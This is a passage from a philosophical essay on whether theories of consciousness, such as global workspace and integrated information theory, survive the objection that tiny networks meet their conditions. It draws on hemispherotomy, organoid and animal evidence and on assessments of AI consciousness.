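The best reply is that the conditions apply together. Suppose a theory requires a workspace in a living nervous system that regulates a body, perceives, acts and remembers. The smallest things that come close to meeting all these conditions are animals, perhaps something like a nematode worm. Many people doubt that worms have experiences, but they are far less certain about worms than about two neurons or a wheeled robot, so the critic would no longer have an obvious counterexample.

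The drawback is that the workspace now does little to exclude the robot, which has a workspace but lacks life and a proper body. Someone who thought that all living animals with nervous systems were conscious, whether or not they had a workspace, would exclude the robot just as easily.

### Conditions that nobody has stated

The theorist may not know all the background conditions. If she says only that the surroundings have to be suitable, she can reply to any example of an unconscious system with a workspace that its surroundings were unsuitable, so no case can count against her theory.

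Most causal claims have unstated conditions. A person who says that striking a match lights it hasn't listed the conditions about damp, wind and the age of the match, and a full list would be long. Her claim is still testable because she can check the conditions separately. If a match fails to light and she blames the damp, someone can feel whether the box is wet, and she can't keep giving that explanation in a dry climate.

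The same rule would make background conditions for consciousness acceptable. A theorist should be able to determine whether a condition holds without first deciding whether the system is conscious, and should name the condition before seeing the awkward case. Arousal meets this standard well because doctors can measure it and it explains much about sleep, coma and anaesthesia. "Normal brain functioning" is a weaker condition because, although one can check whether a brain is working normally, the phrase covers thousands of facts about the brain without identifying which of them matter. It also excludes every laboratory device without a reason, which comes close to making no claim about such devices.

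It would help if researchers could remove the conditions from a brain one at a time and see what happened to consciousness. Illness and surgery have already removed some of these conditions in patients.

### Losing the senses and the muscles

Bayne and colleagues describe a range of partial disconnections. People who lose their sight can still have visual dreams, imagery and vivid hallucinations. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem leaves patients able only to blink and move their eyes up and down. They are fully conscious, and there is every reason to think the few who lose even those movements are too.

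Some conditions cut off both input and output. Certain doses of the anaesthetic ketamine block signals from the world and the body well enough for surgery, but patients can still have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which inflammation damages the nerves, patients lose all movement and much of their sensation, and can seem brain-dead. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

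This is fairly strong evidence that consciousness doesn't require a constant exchange with the world. Perception and action, at least from moment to moment, seem to cause what people experience without being part of its physical basis. An externalist can point out that the disconnection was rarely complete, and that all these brains had spent years perceiving and acting beforehand. The patients who described their experiences also did so only after recovering.

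Bayne and colleagues use the term "island of awareness" for a conscious system with no sensory input and no way to affect a body. They think such islands might exist, and that surgeons or researchers might have already created one. One candidate is a whole brain outside its body. Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and connected them to a machine that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Circulation and many cell functions returned for several hours, and neurons showed some spontaneous activity. The researchers found no brain-wide activity, but their solution contained a substance that inhibits neurons, so the experiment doesn't show what a brain would do without it.

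### Half a brain, still alive

Surgeons create another candidate when they treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherotomy. They cut the connections between the damaged part of the cortex, often an entire hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, and leave the disconnected cortex in the skull with its blood supply. The patient is awake and talks using the other hemisphere, but questioning the patient can't show whether the isolated cortex is conscious.

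Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied ten children who had this surgery, seven with an entire hemisphere disconnected and three with a large part of one. They compared recordings of electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) before surgery with recordings from about 7 to 35 months afterward. The children were awake for every recording, and the researchers used at least three minutes from each that showed no signs of epilepsy.

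After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles per second became stronger over the isolated cortex in all ten children. The researchers also measured the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the signal's power falls as frequency rises. With an exponent of −2, power falls to a quarter each time the frequency doubles, and with −3 it falls to an eighth. More negative values mean that slow activity dominates, as it does in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

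The exponent became more negative over the isolated cortex in all ten children. The researchers compared the results with recordings from 44 children without neurological problems, both awake and asleep. The connected hemisphere had values like those of the awake children. The isolated cortex had values between those of the second stage of non-REM sleep and the third, which is the deepest. In nine of the ten children, its value was outside the range for the awake comparison group.

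The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, but it didn't slow down significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the isolated cortex slowed mainly because it lost input from structures below the cortex, such as the thalamus and brainstem, rather than contact with other cortex. Its activity wasn't quite the same as in normal sleep. The slow waves were smaller and longer, and there were no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

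They conclude that the isolated cortex probably has reduced awareness or none, but they give reasons for caution. People woken from non-REM sleep report a dream 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the study, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Activity in the diseased cortex was already slightly slower than on the other side before surgery. Scalp recordings can also miss a small area that is awake.

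Brain scans give a less clear picture. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people who had had a hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of areas whose activity rises when people daydream or remember things. Only eight isolated hemispheres had a network intact enough to compare. In those eight, the network's areas were still active together much as in healthy people, but their usual negative correlations with areas outside the network were weaker. Bauer and colleagues consider the network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and suggest that the isolated hemispheres, if conscious at all, may be so at a reduced level. An earlier study, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization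 and lower level of consciousness*, also based the conclusion in its title on brain scans.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Colombo and colleagues point out that the default-mode network can survive in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma, so finding it is only weak evidence that someone is conscious. They add that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences, which is a reason to doubt that consciousness requires it.

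The surgery that isolates the hemisphere probably stops the mechanism as well as changing its surroundings. The hemisphere is a huge piece of human cortex with its internal wiring largely intact, but during slow waves its neurons repeatedly fall silent, which prevents the complex back-and-forth activity that both Lamme and the workspace theorists require. They would expect it to be unconscious even if their mechanisms had no background conditions. So if the hemisphere really is unconscious, that is consistent with the mechanism needing certain surroundings to run, but it doesn't support the claim that six units on a bench could run the mechanism and still be unconscious because they lacked the right surroundings.

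A better test would wake up the isolated cortex. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the missing input and restore more normal activity. Activity also seems to depend on the number of neurons. When researchers cut slabs of animal cortex off from the rest of the brain, slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres were active only once every 10 to 33 seconds, while slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres produced a regular slow rhythm of about one cycle per second. Neither size behaved like an awake brain.

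If a stimulated hemisphere behaved like an awake brain, researchers would still need to find out whether it was conscious. One method is to send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure the complexity of the response, which gives a score called the perturbational complexity index. The index correctly detects consciousness in people who are dreaming or under ketamine and can describe their experiences afterwards, but all those people had bodies, brainstems and memories. Someone who thinks that a body is constitutive of consciousness could accept a high score in the isolated hemisphere and reply that the score measures only the mechanism. In a letter to the same journal, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), Cecconi, Laureys and Annen doubted that such complexity amounts to subjective experience.

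### Living circuits on a bench

Brain organoids are closer to the circuit on a bench than any hemisphere is. Researchers grow these small three-dimensional structures from human stem cells, and they resemble parts of a developing brain. According to Bayne and colleagues, neurons in organoids fire and form networks, and some organoids have produced complex waves with features of the EEG of premature babies. Organoids still lack blood vessels and the overall layout of a brain.

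Unlike a disconnected hemisphere, which once helped someone see and move, an organoid has never had any contact with the world. Evidence of consciousness in an organoid would therefore count against the view that a conscious system must have perceived and acted in the past, as well as the view that it must do so now. It would also weaken the claim that a conscious system needs a body to regulate.

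Evidence that an organoid was unconscious would be less useful to the theorist, because organoids lack so many things that she couldn't tell whether it was unconscious for lack of a body, a past, arousal, or the mechanism. The measures are also less reliable in organoids. An organoid might produce brain waves like a baby's without having experiences, or have experiences that depend on a pattern of activity unlike any in a human brain. Bayne and colleagues would still consider it highly suggestive if a well-tested measure gave the same result in an organoid as in conscious people.

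## Limiting a theory to the systems it was built to explain

A theorist can also reject premise 1 with a domain restriction, a limit on the kinds of system her theory makes claims about. Her theory might cover only what separates conscious from unconscious states in humans, or in creatures much like them, and so imply nothing about the six-unit workspace. This claims less than an appeal to background conditions, which implies that the workspace has no experiences because its surroundings are wrong.

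### Claiming less

Background conditions are like a warning on a packet of painkillers that the drug does not work in children, whereas a domain restriction is like a warning that it has not been tested in children. If a six-year-old takes a pill and her headache goes away, only the first warning was wrong.

The table applies this to three versions of workspace theory.

| Version of the theory | Implication for the six-unit network | If the network is conscious | If it isn't |
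|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting is sufficient in any system | conscious | theory survives | theory is false |
| Broadcasting produces experiences only in the right surroundings | not conscious | theory is false | theory survives |
| In humans, the conscious states are the broadcast ones | none | theory survives | theory survives |

The word "only" matters a lot in the middle row. A theorist who says that broadcasting and a living body are *together* sufficient for consciousness has restricted her theory to systems with living bodies, perhaps without noticing. She hasn't yet said whether broadcasting is sufficient without one.

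According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), very small models force theorists to either add requirements, which are often arbitrary, or accept that very basic systems are conscious. Restricting a theory's domain avoids this choice, because a theorist who makes no claim about simple systems doesn't need to exclude them. But then the truth about small networks can neither refute the theory nor support it.

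### Laws with limits

Good scientific laws often have a limited range. Hooke's law states that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. A spring that stretches one centimetre under one newton will stretch ten centimetres under ten newtons, but fifty newtons may bend it permanently out of shape. This does not refute the law, which covers only moderate forces. A theorist might similarly say that two neurons fall outside the range of a theory of human vision, so they are not a fair test of it.

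The evidence about consciousness also has a limited range. *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* defends verbal report as the best measure available. People can respond to something they consciously see in words or by pressing a button, for example, but they can't describe something they don't consciously see. Animals respond only without words, so their behaviour has no built-in sign of which responses reflect an experience. Human brains also share the same basic parts, so it is reasonable to apply one person's reports to other people.

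The evidence for theories of consciousness is narrow even among humans. *Consciousness at sea* quotes a review by Anil Seth and Tim Bayne, who found that theories have mostly focused on perception, especially vision, in awake adults. The paper concludes that this is arguably an inadequate basis for a theory of all conscious states and creatures. A strict theorist might therefore hesitate to apply a theory based on masking to a toothache, let alone to a thermostat.

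Someone who identifies consciousness with a kind of processing can still restrict the theory to certain systems, because some scientific identifications are local. Water is H₂O everywhere, but temperature is not the same thing in every system. The temperature of a gas depends on how fast its molecules move on average. A hot oven with all the air pumped out has no molecules inside to move, but its interior still has a temperature because it is full of thermal radiation. Similarly, consciousness might be broadcasting in humans and something else in an octopus.

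Physicists can explain what a hot gas and a hot vacuum have in common. A thermometer left in either will settle at a reading, and two things at the same temperature pass no net heat to each other. Nobody has a comparable measure of consciousness that works on both a person and an octopus. Without one, a theorist can say that consciousness might consist of something different in an octopus, but can't say how anyone would recognise it.

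### Strong and weak versions of a theory

Integrated information theory seems the least likely candidate for a modest reading, because its supporters apply it to everything. Even so, Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, find a modest version in it. They separate three kinds of thing that a researcher might discover about the brain:

- A **marker** is any evidence that helps to tell whether someone is conscious. It may have nothing to do with producing consciousness.
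- A **neural correlate**, in Chalmers's sense, is minimally sufficient for a particular experience.
- A **constituent** is identical with consciousness, and so both necessary and sufficient for it, as H₂O is for water.

Workspace theorists once took an electrical wave called the P3b to be a neural correlate of consciousness. Later experiments found that people can be conscious of something without the wave, and that the wave can appear without consciousness. The P3b can still be a useful marker for doctors checking whether an unresponsive patient is aware of anything.

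The weak version of integrated information theory treats integrated information as a marker of consciousness. Certain measures of it tend to be high in people who are awake or dreaming and low in people who are comatose or under anaesthesia. Researchers who hold this version choose the measure that best distinguishes these groups. In the strong version, integrated information *is* consciousness, and the right measure follows from axioms about what experience is like. Its supporters have accepted that even a set of inactive logic gates would be conscious.

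Michel and Lau think there is decent evidence for the weak version, and that moving from it to the strong version takes "an unscientific leap of faith". Nobody can calculate the exact amount of integrated information in a brain, because the calculation would take far too long, so experimenters use approximations that don't always agree. People who are awake also think, remember and act more than people in a coma, so the measures may be tracking cognition. A workspace theorist could also claim the same results as support for her theory, if broadcasting works best in a complex network.

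They also think identity is too strict a relation for biology. If an experience is identical with a certain state of tens of thousands of connected parts, changing a single connection would make that same experience impossible. But different biological structures often do the same job. For example, after damage to one side of the front of the brain, the other side may take over.

A loop of two units is a problem only for the strong version of a theory, which says that any system with the relevant property is conscious. Someone can use a smoke alarm to detect fires without believing that a smoke machine is on fire. Likewise, a doctor can measure the complexity of a patient's brain activity to assess consciousness without taking a view on whether logic gates are conscious.

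A marker could work perfectly well in octopuses, and the weak version is limited to people only because the evidence that it works came from people. Not every cautious researcher is entitled to the weak version, though. *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches* (2023) distinguishes researchers who want to test the theory itself, using practical substitutes for its measures, from those who only take inspiration from it. The second group can ignore what the theory implies about two units, but a researcher who counts her results as support for the theory can't, because the claim about two units is part of what she is supporting.

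The weak versions of different theories also hardly compete. Complexity and broadcasting could both be excellent markers of consciousness, as a fever and a rash can both be signs of measles. This will disappoint anyone who hoped the theories would explain what consciousness is.

### Explaining a mechanism

Another defence of limited theories starts from a complaint about the 2020 criteria. Johannes Fahrenfort and Simon van Gaal argue in *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* that these criteria mostly compare what systems do rather than how they do it.

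A quartz watch and a pendulum clock both keep time, but the watch doesn't refute an explanation of how pendulum clocks do it. Similarly, a theory of how the brain's auditory areas produce the experience of rain isn't obviously undermined because a feedforward implant could produce the same words and button presses. This is a fair reply to the unfolding argument, which depends on functional equivalence.

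The complaint applies less clearly to the small network argument. Two neurons that excite each other aren't functionally equivalent to a visual cortex, but the critic argues that they share its mechanism, and Fahrenfort and van Gaal want theories to be about mechanisms.

Proponents of a theory of consciousness could reply that a mechanistic theory explains how a certain kind of system does a certain thing. A theory of how pendulum clocks keep time isn't about playground swings, so a swing that can't tell the time is not a counterexample. That seems right, but people know what a clock has that a swing lacks, because they can see the gears and the hands. If nobody knew, people would reasonably suspect that a theory mentioning only the pendulum had left out something important.

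### Giving up on a general theory

Some philosophers think that the field shouldn't want a theory that covers everything. Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, argues that such a theory would have to identify features that are present in every conscious process and in no unconscious one. It would have to hold for every creature that has ever existed or could exist. He doubts that anyone will find such features, partly because the existing theories already have trouble with humans:

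- Babies seem to perceive colours before they can broadcast them or represent their own perceptions, at least on Ned Block's reading of the evidence. This is awkward for workspace and higher-order theories.
- If someone has to recite random syllables while searching a picture, both activities can be conscious, but they get in each other's way. Ludwig thinks integrated information theory, which makes consciousness a unified whole, can't easily explain this.
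- When objects move fast enough, people report seeing colours that have come loose from the objects. Ludwig has the same experience when he tries to look at individual passengers in a passing subway train.

Ludwig considers whether the theories might instead converge on one account. Dehaene and others, for example, have already combined broadcasting with self-monitoring. But an indefinite number of other theories could also be candidates for inclusion, such as one that links consciousness to the regulation of emotion. Ludwig would rather keep many theories and use each as a source of markers. Each could support "a limited range of generalizations" if its central feature is suitably qualified.

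On this view, a theory restricted to certain systems would be a normal product of the science rather than a failed general theory. But Ludwig's examples all involve experiences that lack a theory's feature, so they count against the claim that the feature is necessary for consciousness. The small network argument involves systems that have the feature but no experience, so it challenges the claim that the feature is sufficient.

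A marker of consciousness is useful only if unconscious processes don't have it. Ludwig compares such features to the densely packed petals that distinguish a dwarf carnation from the other flowers in a garden. The petals would be less helpful in a shop that also sold silk carnations. Similarly, the six-unit workspace may broadcast information without being conscious. To use broadcasting as a marker, a researcher has to know whether only conscious processes broadcast information in the kind of system she is studying.

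Others want the theory that Ludwig thinks is unattainable. He cites Kanai and Fujisawa, who hold that a successful theory must apply equally everywhere in the universe. He also cites Lucia Melloni and colleagues, who think that researchers need a comprehensive theory to determine which animals and machines have experiences and how people may treat them.

### Whether the boundary needs a reason

A theorist who restricts her theory just after hearing about two neurons may seem to be avoiding a counterexample. Her defence depends on what kind of restriction she has made.

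A boundary can mark where a law stops being true. Physicists found the limit of Hooke's law by stretching springs until the law failed, and they can explain it by how the atoms in the metal slip past one another. Nobody can find the limits of workspace theory this way, because if we built smaller and smaller workspaces, we couldn't check whether there was still an experience in each one.

A theory's boundary can also mark where the evidence ends. A researcher who sets the boundary there doesn't have to explain why the theory would fail beyond it, just as a manufacturer who labels a drug "not tested in children" doesn't have to explain why it wouldn't work in children. So the objection that every boundary needs a reason beyond missing evidence is too strong.

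Doerig and colleagues similarly ask that a theory of the normal human brain either generalise to other systems or come with a strong argument that only humans can be conscious. Many researchers can do neither, because they think that dogs are conscious but don't know which feature of dogs makes them so. Doerig and colleagues do allow that a theory might meet this demand later, once somebody has stated its mechanism more precisely.

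A theorist who limits her theory to systems she has evidence about has to apply that limit wherever evidence is missing. She has no data about what it is like to be a crow, just as she has none about a network of six units. If she is willing to apply the theory to crows, she can't cite missing data as her reason for excluding the network.

By this test, several leading theorists can't currently use the reply. The table of commitments that the theories' advocates prepared for Mudrik and colleagues lists the basic mechanisms of conscious access as the same in humans and other species, such as crows. Dehaene also allows for conscious machines in principle, so it would be odd for him to decline to discuss a machine just because it has six units. Recurrent processing theory extends possible experience to other animals "up to insects". Higher-order theories are better placed to use the reply, since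 the table lists them as agnostic about animals, but some versions are compatible with consciousness in any animal that can monitor its own perceptions.

The boundary is also hard to apply consistently. If the theory covers only creatures that can describe their experiences, it excludes newborn babies and the macaques whose neurons supplied some of the best evidence for the workspace. Most researchers would want to include both because they are so much like adult humans, but the theorist then has to say which similarities count. A macaque resembles a person in its cortex, a crow in its problem solving, and a six-unit workspace in its broadcasting. If the theory explains consciousness by broadcasting, it is strange to ignore the one way in which the network resembles a person.

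### The specificity problem

The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this difficulty the specificity problem. In *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), he points out that animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the same architecture as humans, so anyone who applies a theory to them has to decide how much of the human version is essential. For workspace theory, SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022) raises the questions of whether a workspace needs to be connected to a memory for past events, to self-awareness or to planning, and how simple the sharing of information can be.

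The crow is a good example. The table in Mudrik and colleagues describes the key neural feature of the workspace as a sudden activation of neurons in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. Birds don't have the layered cortex that mammals have, so a crow can't have this feature. To include the crow, Dehaene has to describe the feature more abstractly, which he could do in several ways.

| Which signals are conscious | Adult human | Crow | Honeybee | Six-unit network |
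|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that activate prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex | yes | no | no | no |
| Those that reach systems for planning, evaluation and memory of past events | yes | probably | disputed | no |
| Those that win a competition and reach several other processes | yes | yes | probably | yes |

The most detailed statement excludes every animal except mammals, which make up less than 1% of known animal species. The most general one includes a device with two lights and two buttons. The intermediate statement matches the answers most people would like, but nobody derived it from an experiment.

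Experiments on masking can't distinguish between the three statements. When a person sees the arrow, its signal activates the cortical areas, reaches her systems for planning and memory, and reaches several other processes. When she misses it, none of this happens. The statements have different implications only for systems that can't report anything.

Human evidence can sometimes rule out a statement that is too fine. Some patients with brain damage can no longer form memories of events. They forget a conversation within minutes but are obviously conscious during it. Storing a lasting memory of an event is therefore not essential, and a theorist can remove it from the middle row. She could do the same for planning and speech, using patients who have lost those abilities. But illness removes only some parts of an enormous brain and has never left a patient with just six neurons, so it can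 show only that particular parts are unnecessary.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal consciousness, draws a more radical conclusion from the same sort of mismatch. Suppose consciousness is identical with some physical or functional property, and people can discover which one only by investigation, as they discovered that water is H2O. The word "consciousness" then refers to whichever property accompanies experience in humans. But Birch notes that many properties that occur together in humans are found in very different sets of animals. If nothing about the human case singles out one of them, there may be no fact about which property the word refers to. It would then be indeterminate whether many animals are conscious, and so what their moral status is.

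Peter Carruthers goes further. He argues that if workspace theory is correct and fully explains consciousness in other terms, there are no substantive facts to discover about consciousness in other animals. On this view, once someone has described what a crow's brain broadcasts and to what, there is nothing more to find out about whether the crow is conscious. Someone who limits the theory to the systems it was built to explain would then have a much better reason than a lack of data for saying nothing about crows.

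*Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* raises two problems for Carruthers. First, he seems to apply a double standard. He assumes that science could never overturn the ordinary idea that a creature is either conscious or not, with no degrees in between, but he expects it to overturn the equally ordinary idea that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Second, he dismisses too early the possibility that consciousness goes with a core broadcasting mechanism that some other animals definitely share with humans.

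The third premise of the small network argument is that the network is *not* conscious. If Carruthers were right, there might be no fact about that either. He could reply that two neurons clearly don't have a workspace, even if the crow's case is unclear. But that is a claim about two neurons, and he would have to explain what they lack.

### Four answers and a compromise

SelfAwarePatterns connects the specificity problem to the small network argument and summarises four responses that Shevlin considers. Conservatives require something close to the human architecture, liberals accept the simplest version, incrementalists look for a scale in between, and rejectionists reject the question.

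Each of the four positions has a problem. The conservative denies experiences to an octopus because it isn't built like a person, and the liberal has to accept that the six-unit network is conscious. The incrementalist seems more reasonable, but if a crow's workspace makes it, say, half as conscious as a human, the network presumably still has a very small amount of experience. She could instead apply the scale to her confidence, and treat the theory as less reliable the more a system differs from a human. She might then conclude that a crow is likely to be conscious and the network is very unlikely to be. But she would still need to know which differences should lower her confidence.

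Shevlin's own proposal is modest, but it gives theories a larger role than Birch's earlier "theory-light" approach. Birch's approach uses a minimal assumption about what consciousness does, instead of a complete theory, and looks for animals that do those things. Shevlin would use findings about animals to help decide how abstractly to state a theory, and use theories to help interpret those findings. If careful work on behaviour made it very plausible that bees feel pain, for example, that would be a reason to reject any statement of workspace theory that excludes bees.

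This could gradually move a theory towards the right level of abstraction, but mostly by correcting statements that are too fine. Evidence that bees have experiences shows that a statement excluding bees is too fine. To show that a statement is too coarse, researchers need a system that meets it but has no experiences, and they can't find one by studying how bees behave.

Doing without theories doesn't avoid this problem. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch considers researchers who want to compare animals with humans one similarity at a time and remain neutral about theories. To exclude nematodes, plants and bacteria, as they must at some point, they too need minimum requirements for consciousness. An account of these requirements would in one way have to be more ambitious than workspace theory, which gives sufficient conditions but little indication of the minimum. Birch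 thinks this is even harder than building an ordinary theory, and that there is no uncontested evidence to base it on.

### Machines

A theorist who limits her claims to creatures like humans can say almost nothing about whether computers are conscious, since they lack even the nerves and the body to look after that an octopus shares with us. Block discussed Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who functions much like a human but is completely different inside. He argued that we have no rational grounds for deciding whether Data is conscious. Data's behaviour suggests that he is, but he might not be, because he is built so differently from us. The only science of consciousness we have is based on beings that both behave like humans and are built like them.

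People who have to make decisions about AI systems can't easily wait for this to change, so they have tried to use the theories anyway. In their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted the working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. They used several theories to list fourteen indicator properties, including a workspace of limited capacity, global broadcasting and a predictive model of attention. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, but no single property is decisive. A journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, followed in 2025.

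This approach handles uncertainty about the theories well, because assessors don't have to choose one. It also turns each theory's condition into something like one of Michel and Lau's markers. But an indicator can be as coarse or as fine as the theory it came from. On a generous reading, the six-unit network has a workspace of limited capacity and global broadcasting, and the two-unit attention schema has a predictive model of attention. On that reading, an eight-unit device combining them would have three of the fourteen properties. Assessors who don't want to treat the device as a serious candidate for consciousness have to interpret the properties more strictly, and then face Shevlin's question of how strict to be.

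Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published the first results of its Digital Consciousness Model in 2026. The model combines many indicators with several competing views about what consciousness is, and calculates how far the evidence should raise or lower the probability that a system is conscious. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. It counted much more heavily against ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turned people's statements back into questions. That result is sensible, but it doesn't test how the model would treat a tiny system that does meet a theory's conditions, because ELIZA has no workspace and no model of its own attention.

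Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini address that problem in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024). They focus on language agents, programs that connect a language model to other components such as a memory and a planner. They argue that if workspace theory is true, such agents might easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. They then consider the small network argument, which they call the small model objection.

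Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most functional theories have this problem because scientists prefer simple theories, and a simple system can play a simple role. A functional theory that no small model could satisfy would be less attractive in at least that respect. This explains well why the problem is so common, but it doesn't make the implication about ten neurons any easier to believe.

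They also discuss a "within/between" objection, which is close to a domain restriction. The workspace might explain the difference *within* humans between conscious and unconscious information, but not the difference *between* humans and other systems. All humans might have some further feature X that partly explains why the information in their workspace is conscious. Comparing human states with one another would not reveal X, because X is always present. In the case of the small model objection, X would be whatever the small models lack.

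The two objections support different conclusions about language agents. If ten neurons lack X because they are too few, or because they can't reason about anything, a language agent may well have X. If X is having a living body, the agent lacks it too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to both objections, but they don't want people to use them just to end the discussion of whether AI systems could be conscious. A theorist who has limited her theory to humans should agree, because her theory implies nothing about the language agent and so gives her no reason to think that the agent feels nothing.

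## Whether small networks are known to lack consciousness

The replies so far have mostly accepted premise 3, that the small network isn't conscious, and disputed the other premises. But if nobody has good grounds for premise 3, a theorist can decline to accept it without claiming that the network is conscious.

Herzog and colleagues word the premise that small networks lack consciousness in three ways. Near the beginning of their paper, they write that the network "does not exhibit consciousness", which is a claim of fact. Later they write that a theory needs other components *if* one does not want to attribute consciousness to such networks. In the summary, they write only that one would not like to attribute consciousness to them.

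The reluctance to call two neurons conscious is an intuition, a judgement that people make without being able to give much of a reason for it. An experienced nurse's intuition that a patient is about to get worse is good evidence, because she has found out hundreds of times whether such intuitions were right. Nobody has ever found out whether a pair of neurons felt anything, so nobody has been able to improve their intuitions about it in the same way.

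### No data on either side

Doerig and colleagues cite the lack of data on small networks as an objection to the view that some are conscious, but the view that none are has no more data to support it.

The six-unit workspace shows why such data are hard to get. It presses a button when a light is bright enough and does nothing when the light is brief and dim, which looks a bit like a masking experiment. When a person presses a button, researchers treat it as a report because they already assume that she is conscious and understands the question. The network's button press shows only that one signal won the competition. Anyone who counts it as a report, or dismisses it as one, is already assuming an answer to whether the network has experiences.

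Without evidence, "no" is a sensible default only if we would expect to see evidence if the answer were "yes". It is sensible for a rhinoceros in the kitchen, because a rhinoceros would be hard to miss. But two neurons with a faint experience would behave exactly like two neurons without one, so observing them should not change anyone's confidence that they are conscious. Someone can still start out thinking that consciousness in two neurons is very improbable, but that judgment rests entirely on their prior assumptions.

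### How sure a critic has to be

Critics can answer that they don't need to know that premise 3 is true. On this reading, they require only that the theory determine whether the network is conscious and explain the answer.

This request is fair, but it makes the argument much weaker. The original argument concluded that the theory lacks something. Now a workspace theorist can reply that the network is conscious because it broadcasts. She has answered the question from her own theory, and the critic needs premise 3 again to say that she is wrong.

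The weaker version still applies to theorists who deny that the network is conscious while holding a theory that implies it is. These include many workspace theorists, who don't usually grant consciousness to small networks. This version doesn't apply to Michel and Lau, who deny that a few nodes are conscious and give a reason from higher-order theory.

There is also a version for people who are merely fairly confident of premise 3. If a theory implies that the network is conscious, the theory can't be more probable than the network's being conscious. So if p is the probability that the network is *not* conscious,

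probability of the theory ≤ 1 − p

A critic who is 99 per cent sure that the network feels nothing can give the theory a probability of at most 1 per cent. At 70 per cent, the limit rises to 30 per cent, and the theory could easily remain the best one available. Conversely, someone who is 40 per cent confident that broadcasting is sufficient in any system has to think there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the six units are conscious. Most people would rather lower their confidence in the theory, but they could consistently accept that chance instead. Which response is justified depends on how good their reasons are for a high value of p.

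### Clear cases

Giulio Tononi accepted that a large grid of simple logic gates would be conscious, and reminded his critics that people once found it obvious that the sun goes round the earth. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies that there is no agreed definition of consciousness to test intuitions against, so we need the intuitions to establish what the word means. He adds that if a new kind of thermometer indicated that boiling water was colder than ice, we would throw it away, because "heat" means whatever boiling water has more of than ice.

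Aaronson thinks we start from clear cases in the same way. People are conscious, while rocks, walls and Microsoft Word are not. A definition that gets these wrong defines something other than consciousness. A good definition might surprise us about harder cases, such as fish, fetuses, coma patients and hypothetical AIs.

This is a strong argument against any theory that ranks a simple circuit above a human being, which is what Aaronson thinks integrated information theory does. It is weaker against a theory that gives two neurons a trace of experience, because premise 3 is about which things have no consciousness, and the argument only supports a ranking. Comparing ice with boiling water shows which has more heat, but it doesn't show that ice has none. Ice is 273 degrees above absolute zero, and an ice cube dropped into liquid nitrogen makes it boil. Physicists kept the everyday ranking of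 hot and cold things and rejected the everyday idea that cold things contain no heat.

### Faces, movement and visible parts

People use fairly superficial cues to decide what has a mind. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly everyone described the shapes as characters with motives. In 2010, the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that people without philosophical training tended to say that a simple robot saw red, but not that it felt pain, though they may only have meant that the robot could detect red. Two neurons have no face, don't move and don't resemble anything people are used to caring about, so people would probably think them mindless whether or not they were.

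The workings of a small network are also easy to see. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another, with nothing to explain perception. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, connects this thought experiment with how audiences respond to theories about the brain. Francis Crick equated human consciousness with neurons oscillating together 40 times a second, Nicholas Humphrey equated it with feedback loops in the sensory system, and both reported that popular audiences strongly resisted their views. Schwitzgebel suspects a similar prejudice against large entities "whose mechanisms we can see".

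If consciousness is physical, then some mechanism in the brain is enough for it, and that mechanism would presumably also look lifeless to someone walking around inside it. The feeling that mere parts can't have experiences would then be wrong about that mechanism, which makes it poor evidence about two neurons.

The intuition also comes from noticing that two neurons can't remember a face, plan a route or want anything. If someone is much surer that two neurons lack consciousness than that Block's billion people with radios do, visible parts can't explain the difference, because both systems have them. The extra confidence must come from how little the two neurons do. This is a better reason, but it assumes that consciousness requires doing a lot.

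### Strange consequences everywhere

Schwitzgebel gives a more general reason not to reject a theory just because it implies something absurd. He calls a view bizarre if most people without special training confidently believe it is false, and he argues that every well-developed theory of the mind is bizarre in some respect.

He takes one of his examples, pain, from the philosopher David Lewis. A theory of pain seems to face Block's choice between chauvinism, which denies pain to Martians, and liberalism, which grants it to a contraption of beer cans and windmills. Lewis avoids the choice by identifying pain with whatever state *normally* plays the causal role of pain in one's population. But then two people could be identical in every molecule and only one of them be in pain, because they belong to different populations, and killing the right group of other people could relieve someone's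 pain.

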